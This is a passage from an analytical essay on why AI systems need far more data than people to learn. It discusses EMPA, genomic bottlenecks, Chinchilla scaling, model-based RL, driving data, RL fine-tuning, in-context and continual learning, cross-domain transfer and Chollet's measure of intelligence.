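Tsividis, Loula and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) and gave a program some of the knowledge people have. Their program, EMPA, starts with concepts of objects, physical contact, goals, and agents that chase or flee. It describes a game with a few rules for how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what ends the game. As it plays, it searches for the rules that best explain what has happened so far and uses them to simulate possible moves. It also deliberately brings together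 objects that haven't yet touched.

The researchers compared how efficiently EMPA and 300 people learned 90 simple games, rating players higher for finishing more levels in fewer moves. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, and better than people's on about two thirds of those games. DDQN, a standard RL program without these concepts, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, players push boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 moves, while DDQN took 250,000 moves to finish two and hadn't finished the rest after a million.

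The built-in concepts help so much because they leave little to learn. EMPA's language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games with ten kinds of object, but 125 well-chosen yes/no questions are enough to identify any one of them, because 2¹²⁵ is about 4 × 10³⁷. DDQN has no such list of possibilities and has to adjust a large number of weights. EMPA also depended on its way of exploring, and it failed at many games when Tsividis and colleagues replaced that with random moves.

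EMPA had two advantages over people. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to find them in a picture. The games were also written in the same language that EMPA uses for its guesses. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in environments that match its concepts less closely. Still, their result shows that the right prior can remove nearly all of a thousands-fold gap in data needs, at least in simple games.

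The source of this knowledge is less clear. Dubey and colleagues note that the expectations that mattered most in their game also appear earliest in childhood. Infants have some notion of an object by two months and begin to group similar things at three to five months, but they can't reliably tell a safe step from a cliff until about 18 months. This order fits the idea that people inherit core knowledge as a starting point, though early learning could also produce it.

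### What fits in a genome

If evolution had given people the equivalent of a pretrained network, the genome would have to contain it. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel repeats his objection that 3 gigabytes is far too little for this. His figure seems to count one byte for each letter of DNA, but there are only four letters, so each needs just two bits:

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9\ \text{bits} = 0.75\ \text{gigabytes}$$

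The correction strengthens Patel's argument. He estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, these take up 10 terabytes, 13,000 times as much space as the genome. The brain has 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, or 25,000 for every bit in the genome.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". In a 2019 paper he pointed out that the genome can't list the brain's connections one by one, so it must contain rules for growing them. For example, a rule that makes one type of cell connect to nearby cells of another type could produce billions of synapses. Learning rules and reward functions can be equally short. A program that trains a model with trillions of parameters may adjust all of them with one formula written in a few lines of code.

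The genome's size alone doesn't quite rule out a trained network inside it. At four bits per parameter, 0.75 gigabytes could store a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and current models of that size can hold a conversation. But the genome also has to encode the rest of the body, and comparisons between mammals suggest that natural selection has preserved only about 8% of the genome. That 8% is 60 megabytes, enough for 120 million parameters, which is roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. Evolution also can't have stored the knowledge that language models get from pretraining, since children learn whichever language they hear, and most of what they read about is too recent.

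The genome might still contain some skills in compressed form. In 2024, Zador and colleagues compressed the weights of small trained networks by several orders of magnitude and recovered networks that performed well before any further training. Similar compression may explain how a newborn zebra can run. For people, a comparison with chimpanzees suggests that the crucial inherited information is small. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, which would take roughly 40 megabytes to list, and also by some longer insertions and deletions. Most of these differences probably have no effect, but they must include whatever allows children, but not chimpanzees, to learn a full language.

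### Innate rewards

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, argued in an interview with Patel that evolution's most important contribution was good reward functions, which determine the outcomes a learner treats as good or bad. Hunger and pain are examples in people, and curiosity and the wish for approval may be others. A baby who enjoys watching faces and making things happen will spend much of the day taking in useful data, even if its learning rule is ordinary.

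The best evidence from AI comes from games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points. Agents that learn only from the score rarely begin to improve, so researchers added an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. This reward helped DeepMind's Agent57, introduced in 2020, become the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a popular Atari collection. Agent57 needed about 80 billion frames, or more than 40 years of play. A 2022 successor achieved the same result with 390 million frames, about 75 days of play for each game. The curiosity reward made these games learnable, but most of the later reduction in frames came from changes to the learning method.

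Evolution also required an enormous number of lives to produce its reward functions. A simple curiosity reward is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write the social rewards of a human child, and developers may have to use a lot of computing power to find an equivalent.

### Whether size explains it

Larger models usually need less data to reach the same level, so people might learn from little data because the brain is so large. We can test this with the Chinchilla scaling law, named after the model in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The researchers trained over 400 models and measured each one's loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. They fitted the formula

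$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are constants. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a larger model and more data. The best choice is the compute-optimal point, where increasing the model's size by 1% would reduce the loss as much as increasing the data by 1%:

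$$\frac{aA}{N^a} = \frac{bB}{D^b}$$

At this point the size penalty is $b/a$ times the data penalty, so together they equal $(1 + b/a)\,B/D^b$. Now suppose the model has unlimited parameters. The size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can grow to the old total without raising the loss. If $D'$ is the smaller amount of data that the model now needs,

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^b} \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

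With the original constants, $a = 0.3392$ and $b = 0.2849$, the saving is a factor of 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original results from a graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected constants, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1. Patel rounds the saving to 10 and concludes that size can't explain a gap of thousands or more.

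It is very uncertain how many parameters a synapse is worth, but Patel's conclusion doesn't depend on the number. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the corrected formula implies that a model the size of the brain would match Chinchilla with about 210 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, a reduction by a factor of 6.7. Making the model a thousand times larger still would hardly reduce the data it needs.

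Size matters more for models far from the compute-optimal point. Developers often train small models on much more data than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. The table uses three ratios from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and applies the corrected formula to each model. The last column compares the reduced amount of data with the 260 million tokens that a keen reader encounters by age 18.

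| Model | Tokens per parameter | Training tokens | Tokens needed at unlimited size | Saving | Multiple of a keen reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 20 | 1.4 trillion | 190 billion | 7 | 720 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 286 | 2 trillion | 54 billion | 37 | 210 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 1,875 | 15 trillion | 90 billion | 170 | 350 |

The smallest Llama 3 model trained on 58,000 times as many tokens as the keen reader encounters. On these figures, its developer's choice to keep it small accounts for a factor of 170, and a factor of about 350 remains.

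These estimates extrapolate far beyond the original models, which had at most 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A brain-sized model with 210 billion tokens would have one token for every 700 parameters. The formula failed for the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, and Besiroglu and colleagues left these out of their main fit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) explains that a very large model can memorise a small dataset and then do worse on new examples, as happened in the paper's experiments with images of handwritten digits. If so, unlimited model size would reduce the data needed by less than the formula predicts.

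Other formulas give similar results. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that model size and data interact, and that raising the sum of the two penalties to a power fits the results better. The same derivation works for this formula because the power cancels out, though its exponents differ and would change the number. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that choices such as which formula to fit can lead to significantly different conclusions. But the 2025 experiment with 200 million tokens also produced an estimate that unlimited computing power would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about five.

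The formula also describes only how one kind of network predicts text. People are worse at guessing the next token than language models were in 2022, so a well-read 18-year-old hasn't reached Chinchilla's loss with less data, and that loss is a poor measure of what she has learned. Some kinds of fast learning also don't require a large brain. A honeybee has about a million neurons and can learn within a few visits which colour of flower has nectar, presumably because it evolved a strong prior about flowers.

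### Practice in imagination

People may also learn more from each experience. In the usual kind of RL for language models, the model learns from attempts it actually makes. In model-based RL, the learner also builds a world model, which predicts the result of each possible action, and can use it to try out actions before taking them. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) suggests that people do something like this. A competent player of the Atari game Frostbite could probably switch to a new goal with little or no extra practice, which is hard to explain unless the player has a model of the game that is separate from any one goal.

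*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most data-efficient programs of this kind. The program turns each screen into a compact description, predicts how that description and the score would change after each action, and searches through several possible futures before it moves. It also goes back over old experience with its latest world model, so it can learn something new from a game it played badly earlier.

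Wang and colleagues tested EfficientZero V2 on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play for each. They scaled the scores so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1. The human scores come from games testers who also had about two hours of practice, which makes the comparison unusually even. EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, but it beat the human score in only 15 of the 26 games. Three games, Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix, account for more than half of the mean. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 against the human 69,571, and in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, it never scored.

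Most of the games it succeeds at are fast and give frequent rewards. Many of the games it fails at require long exploration or patience, which is where the prior knowledge that Dubey and colleagues studied should help most. A world model may not be essential. BBF doesn't plan with one, relying instead on a larger network and heavy reuse of its data, and it had a mean of 2.25 and a median of 0.92.

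Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap introduced in 2025, learned to play Minecraft without playing the real game. It first learned to simulate the game from 2,500 hours of video of people playing, then practised inside that simulation. It was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft using only recorded data, although it succeeded in fewer than 1% of its attempts. An earlier program had used about 100 times as much data and done worse. When only 100 of the 2,500 hours showed which keys the players had pressed, Dreamer 4 still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions.

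Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, doubts that we can learn much about people from such results. In a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, he compared them to AlphaZero, a board-game program that trained by playing 40 million games against itself. He would still consider the 40 million games important even if the program had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest. He argued that people can't pay much attention to the world while they imagine or replay something, so mental practice takes time away from real experience. Someone suggested that people might run fast simulations unconsciously, but Byrnes found that implausible. His objection applies to comparisons of how people and machines learn, but matters less to a developer who has plenty of computing power and little data.

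Newer work on language models has also used extra computation to reduce the need for data. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents based on related ones in the same collection, then added its output to the training text. For some models, this gave up to 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple rules on a grid. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and the patterns helped more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. These gains are useful but far smaller than the difference in data needs between people and models.

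The brain might have a better rule for changing its connections. It almost certainly doesn't use backpropagation, the method AI developers use to calculate how to adjust each weight. Neuroscientists have proposed several rules that real neurons could follow, but none has matched backpropagation in large networks. This may only be because current chips suit backpropagation well, so it doesn't rule out a better, undiscovered method.

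### Learning to drive

Driving is a common example of the gap. Patel says that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which is 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. By 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers had covered 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. These totals are about 330,000 and 17 million times the teenager's 600 miles.

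The teenager has also spent 16 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. At 15 waking hours a day, that is about 88,000 hours. Driving Waymo's 200 million miles at 30 miles an hour would take 6.7 million hours, or 76 times as long, and driving Tesla's would take 3,800 times as long. Patel says the gap is still at least three to four orders of magnitude when we count all 16 years, which fits Tesla's total but not Waymo's.

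Neither total measures how much data a car needs to learn to drive. Most of the miles come from a service that is already operating, and the companies don't train on all of them. Some of the driving mainly helps show that the cars are safe. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so even a perfect driver would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles before we could be confident that it was safer than human drivers. But Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, which its total leaves out.

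The standard of safety also differs. Newly qualified teenagers crash far more often than experienced drivers, while Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. Much of Waymo's data goes into avoiding rare accidents, and a teenager doesn't reach that standard in 20 hours.

The size of the car's computer may also matter. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. Tesla and Waymo can use much larger models during training, and both train their software in simulations made by world models, so they have one ingredient that language models may lack. But the network that steers a Tesla has to fit in the car's memory. In the Chinchilla formula, extra data can't remove the error caused by a small network, so each further improvement takes more data than the last.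 Nobody has shown that driving follows this formula, but the network's size is a plausible reason why billions of miles of driving haven't solved the problem.

### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with all of Waymo's data, and he proposes a fairer test. Any known general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then get 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He says that no existing algorithm would become a human-level driver this way, because if one could, somebody would already have used it. The approach would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He concludes that the brain must be able to do something that current algorithms can't, even with the same data.

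He was replying to a LessWrong essay which argued that priors, size and known methods explain most of the gap. Its author agreed that some ideas are still missing, especially for learning a world model that carries over to new tasks, but expected them to resemble current methods. The author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Such a model would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer. Even if the author is right, the system would not pass Byrnes's test, because two years is far more than 30 hours.

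In 2024 Waymo's researchers described EMMA, a version of Google's Gemini model with further training on driving. On one public dataset, which has under four hours of driving for training, EMMA predicted where human drivers would go about as well as the best earlier systems. Its general pretraining seems to have replaced a lot of driving data, much as a teenager's childhood experience does. But predicting a driver's path for the next three seconds is much easier than driving, because the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. Gemini also learned from far more text than any teenager has read.

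Byrnes seems to be right that no known system learns to drive as a teenager does. It is less clear that a single missing algorithm explains this, since nobody has trained a model as large as the brain on 18 years of varied experience. He also guesses that, with the right algorithm, one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI. The evidence on sample efficiency gives little support to this guess, because most known methods of saving data use more computing power for each example.

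## How trained AI systems acquire further skills

An educated adult and a pretrained model have both already learned a great deal, so comparing how each learns one more skill is fairer than comparing everything they have ever learned. For example, a programmer who knows two programming languages can probably write useful code in a third after a few weeks of practice with a manual, and she will still have most of the skill the next year.

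A developer can teach the language to a pretrained model through in-context learning, by putting the manual or some sample programs in the input. The developer can also use fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning requires an environment, which is a set of tasks with software that scores the model's attempts.

| Route | What people supply | Attempts the model makes | What remains afterwards |
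|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | A few examples or a manual | None needed | Nothing, once the text leaves the input |
| Fine-tuning | Worked examples, often thousands | None, since it imitates the examples | A lasting change that may weaken other skills |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks and a way to score them, often thousands | Thousands to hundreds of thousands | A lasting change, often with less harm to other skills |

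### Hundreds of experts for each skill

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that even pretrained models are very slow to add skills. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking criteria, and that the model then makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. Data companies even advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. Patel thinks a head start from evolution can't explain the difference between models and people, because an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

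Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe one round of such training in detail. They work for Surge AI, which sells this kind of data. Experts wrote 1,700 programming tasks for Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters. The model attempted each task eight times, making about 13,600 attempts in all. Each attempt's score was the share of hidden checks it passed, or zero if it broke existing software. The training then compared the eight scores for each task and made the steps in the better attempts more likely.

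This comparison teaches the model nothing when all eight scores are the same. If the scores were only pass or fail, and each attempt had a probability $q$ of passing, the chance of eight identical scores would be

$$q^8 + (1-q)^8$$

If a model passes a task 5% of the time, it will fail all eight attempts in about 66% of sets, and those sets would be useless for training. Giving credit for each check passed makes fewer sets useless. Even so, a score is much less informative than a colleague's explanation of what went wrong, which a human trainee can usually ask for.

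Published experiments support Patel on the number of tasks, but they use fewer attempts at each than he describes. The eight attempts per task used by Mehta and her colleagues are at the low end. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 problems. The model went through the set 15 times and made eight attempts at each problem every time, which comes to 120 attempts per problem and 600,000 in total. Commercial developers may well use more. A programmer who did one of Surge's tasks every working day would need more than 50 years to make even 13,600 attempts.

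But Kimi K2.7 Code could already program before this training. Its typical failed run on DeepSWE, a test of adding features to existing software, passed 86% of the checks on the new feature. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the training mostly taught it to complete tasks fully, for example by meeting every requirement and testing more than the obvious cases. This is closer to professional reliability than to basic competence, and people also take much longer to become reliable than to become competent. Patel overstates the gap by using a lower standard for people, that of picking up a new programming language, though a gap remains because few programmers need 50 years to become reliable.

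### Learning from the current input

Patel's critics reply that he compares people with the wrong kind of machine learning. A commenter in crescit_eundo's Hacker News thread *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) calls in-context learning the direct counterpart of human learning, because it can work from a few samples or even one. The LessWrong essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says that leading models often pick up a new notation from a single example, and can use unfamiliar software after reading its documentation once.

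When a model is given examples in its prompt, it may learn something new from them, or they may only show it which familiar task to do. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues gave models examples with random labels, so that an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative". The models did almost as well as with correct labels, which suggests that they could already judge reviews and had only recognised the task. But when Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed all the labels in 2023, the largest models often followed the reversed rule, while smaller ones mostly kept to the usual meanings. So a large enough model can learn at least a simple rule that contradicts its training.

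In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether models could learn to translate a whole language, Kalamang, using material from a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. Fewer than 200 people in Indonesia speak Kalamang, and it has almost no presence on the web. The best model result for translating English into Kalamang was 45.8 on a 0-to-100 scale of overlap with a correct translation, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the entire book in its input, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person but was worse at translating from Kalamang into English.

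This is strong evidence that in-context learning can go beyond what a model already knows. But Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all of the benefit came from the book's translated examples and hardly any from its explanations of grammar, whereas a human student would expect to learn from both.

*Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) directly compares how people and three open models learned the same invented facts, a ranking of Einstein, Elvis Presley and three American presidents by imaginary skill at chess. The learners saw statements about neighbours in the ranking, always with the two names in the same order, and had to say whether each was true. A later test reversed the names and also asked about people further apart in the ranking.

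People took ten repetitions to get more than 90% of the statements right. In-context learning took two, and fine-tuning took 35. On the later test, people averaged 86–90% and the fine-tuned models 73–79%, with in-context learning in between. The fine-tuned models got every original statement right but did no better than chance when the names were reversed.

The critics are therefore right that in-context learning can be faster than human learning. Fine-tuning took 3.5 times as many repetitions as people needed, far less than the thousands-fold difference in lifetime data. People and models differed more in what they could do with the facts. Many of the people combined the statements into a single ranking without being told to. When Han and McClelland put that ranking into the input of one model, Llama 3.1, it got nearly every answer right, so it could use the ranking but had not formed it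 unprompted.

The result comes from models released by 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. The researchers also excluded the 18 of 72 people who failed to learn the statements, which raised the human average.

### Making it last

In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so a model starts a new conversation with no more skill in Kalamang than it had before it was given the book, and someone has to supply the book again. A person who studied the book would forget some of it but could build on the rest for years.

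A longer input only postpones the problem. At Patel's estimate of 2,000 words an hour, a clerk takes in 4 million words, or over 5 million tokens, in a working year of 2,000 hours. Leading models can take in about a million tokens. The Hacker News commenter also concedes that models suffer from "context rot", using their input less reliably as it gets longer. Developers can have an agent save notes instead, but someone or something has to decide what to save, and old notes can mislead the agent when the job changes.

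The alternative is continual learning, in which the weights change as the model works. The main obstacle is forgetting. The same weights store many skills, so a change that improves one can damage another. Yang and colleagues trained a model on science questions until it scored 38.3% on a science test. After further training on mathematics, its science score fell to 25.4%. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues reported that teaching a model new facts by ordinary fine-tuning reduced its score on a separate set of factual questions by 89%. When they changed only the parts of a special memory that were most relevant to the new facts, the model learned as much and its score fell by only 11%.

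Another method turns in-context learning into lasting learning. In a version described in January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues give one copy of a model a worked example in its input, then train a second copy, which doesn't see the example, to respond as the first would. The model learned new tasks better this way than by ordinary fine-tuning, and forgot less.

These experiments teach a limited set of facts or skills, whereas a clerk picks up small things every day without anyone marking them as worth learning. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that continual learning in fields where success is hard to check will need such a way to move knowledge from the input into the weights, along with a world model for practising in imagination. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the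 effects of advanced AI, counts training of this kind among several promising routes. But in September 2026 it still describes AI as weaker than people at learning a new skill from little data and at applying it in new situations. Continual learning has some promising methods in 2026, but deployed systems still depend heavily on notes and on retraining by their developers.

### Whether training in one field helps in others

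Developers would need much less data for each skill if training in one field improved many others. Researchers have tested this mostly with mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. Their results seem to conflict.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 16 tests to compare 18 open models with their versions before reinforcement learning. Scores rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the fields the models had trained in and fell by 3.19 points in other fields. One coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 in other fields. Because these models had all trained in different ways, the researchers also trained copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. Training on either mathematics or code helped with the other, but not with subjects such as law and medicine.

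Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found much wider benefits. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, once with reinforcement learning and once with fine-tuning on another model's worked solutions.

| Average score on four tests | Before | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
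| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper gives 60.0 as the middle figure for reinforcement learning, but the four scores average 51.0.) Both methods improved mathematics by a similar amount, but fine-tuning seriously harmed ordinary conversation and instruction-following, while reinforcement learning slightly improved them. The gain in other reasoning is less general than it looks, because most of it comes from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Scores on the other three tests rose by an average of 9.5 points.

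Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately in each of four fields and tested it in all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

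Training on logic problems about liars and truth-tellers improved the model's mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. The logic problems probably didn't teach the model much algebra. Yang and colleagues think that it had already been trained on a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that almost any reinforcement learning brought this knowledge out. The science scores also suggest that the gains were not all new knowledge. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, but the model started at around 10% and was still below 20% after training on mathematics, so at least part of that improvement must come from giving a usable answer more often.

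Other experiments fit this explanation. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on logic puzzles raised a pretrained model's score on a mathematics test to 68.4%, close to the 69.0% scored by a version its developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

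Much of the disagreement probably comes from the models' starting points. The wide benefits appear mainly in models fresh from pretraining, which have not yet learned to answer questions properly. Hu and colleagues mostly studied models that had already been trained to do this, and found narrow benefits. Leading models have already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the narrower results are probably the better guide to how much training they would need to learn another skill. However, the models in these experiments are small, and larger ones may generalise better.

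The benefits of training do spread to other tasks in the same field. After training on its 1,700 tasks, Mehta and colleagues' model improved on all six outside coding tests they tried, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The 20-point gain means only that it solved five tasks out of 20 instead of one, but the improvement across all the tests was too large to be chance. Mehta and colleagues also cite earlier work at Surge in which training on office tasks, with no programming, raised a model's score on a coding test from 20.5% to 26.3%. Office work and coding both require a model to use several tools and keep track of many instructions, and these may be shared elements of the kind that help people move between similar jobs.

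Skills can also transfer in only one direction. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to choose the best of several answers. Training on mathematics helped them judge code, but training on code hardly helped them judge mathematics.

### Reed's argument about practice

If skills spread mostly to similar tasks, a model needs practice in each kind of work. The data for that practice may not exist, and learning more from each example can't help when there are no examples. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most of them. He therefore disputes the idea that automating AI research would soon produce an AI that is better than people at everything.

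Reed accepts that the web contains a lot of text about most jobs, but says little of it records anyone doing them. Code is an exception, because a program is the finished work. He compares current methods for most other work to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. The Kalamang experiments somewhat support his distinction, since the models learned from translated sentences, which are examples of the task, and gained little from descriptions of the grammar.

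Reed argues that simulated practice doesn't solve the problem because its designers have to know what success looks like. He says that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known coding test. If grading is this unreliable for code, it will be worse for negotiating a sale. A simulation also can't include information that doesn't exist until people act, such as how customers will respond to a new product. Reed concludes that AI systems will have to get most of their practice by doing real work.

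Reed seems right that most useful tasks lack good data, but human beginners lack it too. No one has recorded how a particular office handles its unusual returns, so a new clerk learns this on the job, from only a few cases. Reed is also right that greater sample efficiency is useless with no data at all, but it matters a great deal once a system has begun the work. A system that needed ten cases could learn the office's routine in a week, while one that needed 10,000 might never get enough.

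Reed also doubts that researchers could develop a good method of continual learning without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Forethought answers that a learning method often transfers much better than the network it produces. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same method to master each game separately. Likewise, human learning evolved among hunter-gatherers but also works for physics. These examples show that a method can transfer widely, but not how to find one that learns as quickly as people do.

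### One trained system, many copies

Patel himself points out that slow learning may not matter much commercially, because a developer can copy a trained model and spread the cost of training over billions of uses. Nobody would train a person who had to read all the public code on the internet to become a competent programmer, since that person could work on only one project at a time.

Teaching a model a skill is worth the cost only if enough people need that skill. Suppose, for illustration, that teaching a bookkeeping skill costs $10 million for a model and $2,000 for a person. A single business would do better to train a person. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the model pays for itself once it saves training 5,000 people, and the United States alone has about 1.5 million bookkeeping clerks. But if only 50 people in the world needed the skill, teaching the model would cost $200,000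 for each of them.

Copying also makes data easier to collect. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, an AI system would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. That is roughly a thousand times what one trainee gets in that time, so the extra data could make up for learning hundreds of times more slowly than a person.

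Forethought's larger conclusion depends on better learning methods as well as copying. Forethought accepts that today's methods would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy, and that reinforcement learning still seems to generalise only to a fairly limited extent. It expects AI systems that do AI research to invent methods at least as sample-efficient as people, after which AI could learn most work in competitive industries within about a year. This is a forecast about future systems, so it isn't evidence that current systems learn as people do.

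The reply from copying works best for common, stable tasks that a computer can record and someone can check, such as routine programming, standard contracts and much bookkeeping. It is weaker for work that keeps changing. Patel includes even some software engineering here, because engineers regularly meet problems unlike anything in the training data. Research is harder still, because a new problem has no stock of solved examples.

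The reply hardly applies to knowledge that is useful in only one place. An office's filing habits, its difficult customers and its unwritten rules about who approves what have no value to other businesses, so no other business would help pay for an AI system to learn them. If a company's knowledge would be valuable elsewhere, the company may refuse to let a developer use it. Forethought suggests training a separate version of the model for each such company, and having AI systems shadow the one person who does a particular job, as apprentices do. Both would protect the company's knowledge, but they would give up most of the savings from copying, and the AI system would again have to learn from about as much experience as a new employee gets.

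## Tests of learning unfamiliar tasks

A new employee can learn from a handful of cases. To find out whether an AI system can too, researchers have to test it on tasks that are new to both the system and its developer. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that only such tests measure intelligence, and he designed the first version of one, ARC-AGI. The test now has three versions. AI systems did very badly on each at first but have since scored above 90% on all three, at least under some conditions.

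### Why skill alone can mislead

Chollet points out that developers can make a program skilled at any task they know in advance, either by writing the necessary knowledge into it or by giving it more training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game with a good move for each, then copy the move from the stored situation most like the current one. It could play very well without having learned anything useful for another game. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which practised the strategy game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of the public being able to play against it, less skilled players found reliable ways to win.

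Skill at a task is better evidence of learning ability in a person than in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must be good at learning. A chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers' ability to learn.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

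and its intelligence is the average of these scores over all the tasks that matter to us. Priors are the share of the solution that the system has before it starts. Experience is the relevant information it gets from practice, in the same units. If a slow learner has to meet the same information several times, it counts every time, so experience can be more than 1.

Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a good solution has to go beyond what worked in training and what the system already knew. Suppose a learner has seen that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are "yes", but this rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the correct answer is "yes".

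Here are invented figures for two systems that learn the same card game, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5:

| | Skill | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.15 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

System A plays better, but B is four times as intelligent by this measure. Chollet warns against comparing systems that reach very different skill levels, and prefers to compare how much experience each needs to reach the same level. If A needed an experience of 1.0 to reach a skill of 0.6, it would score 0.25 at that level, still well below B's score.

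Chollet defines the measure's terms using Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute, so nobody can calculate the measure exactly. It also leaves out part of what people mean by intelligence. An elderly surgeon with excellent judgement may learn new techniques slowly, but few people would call her unintelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but also doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it.

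### Chollet's view of human generality

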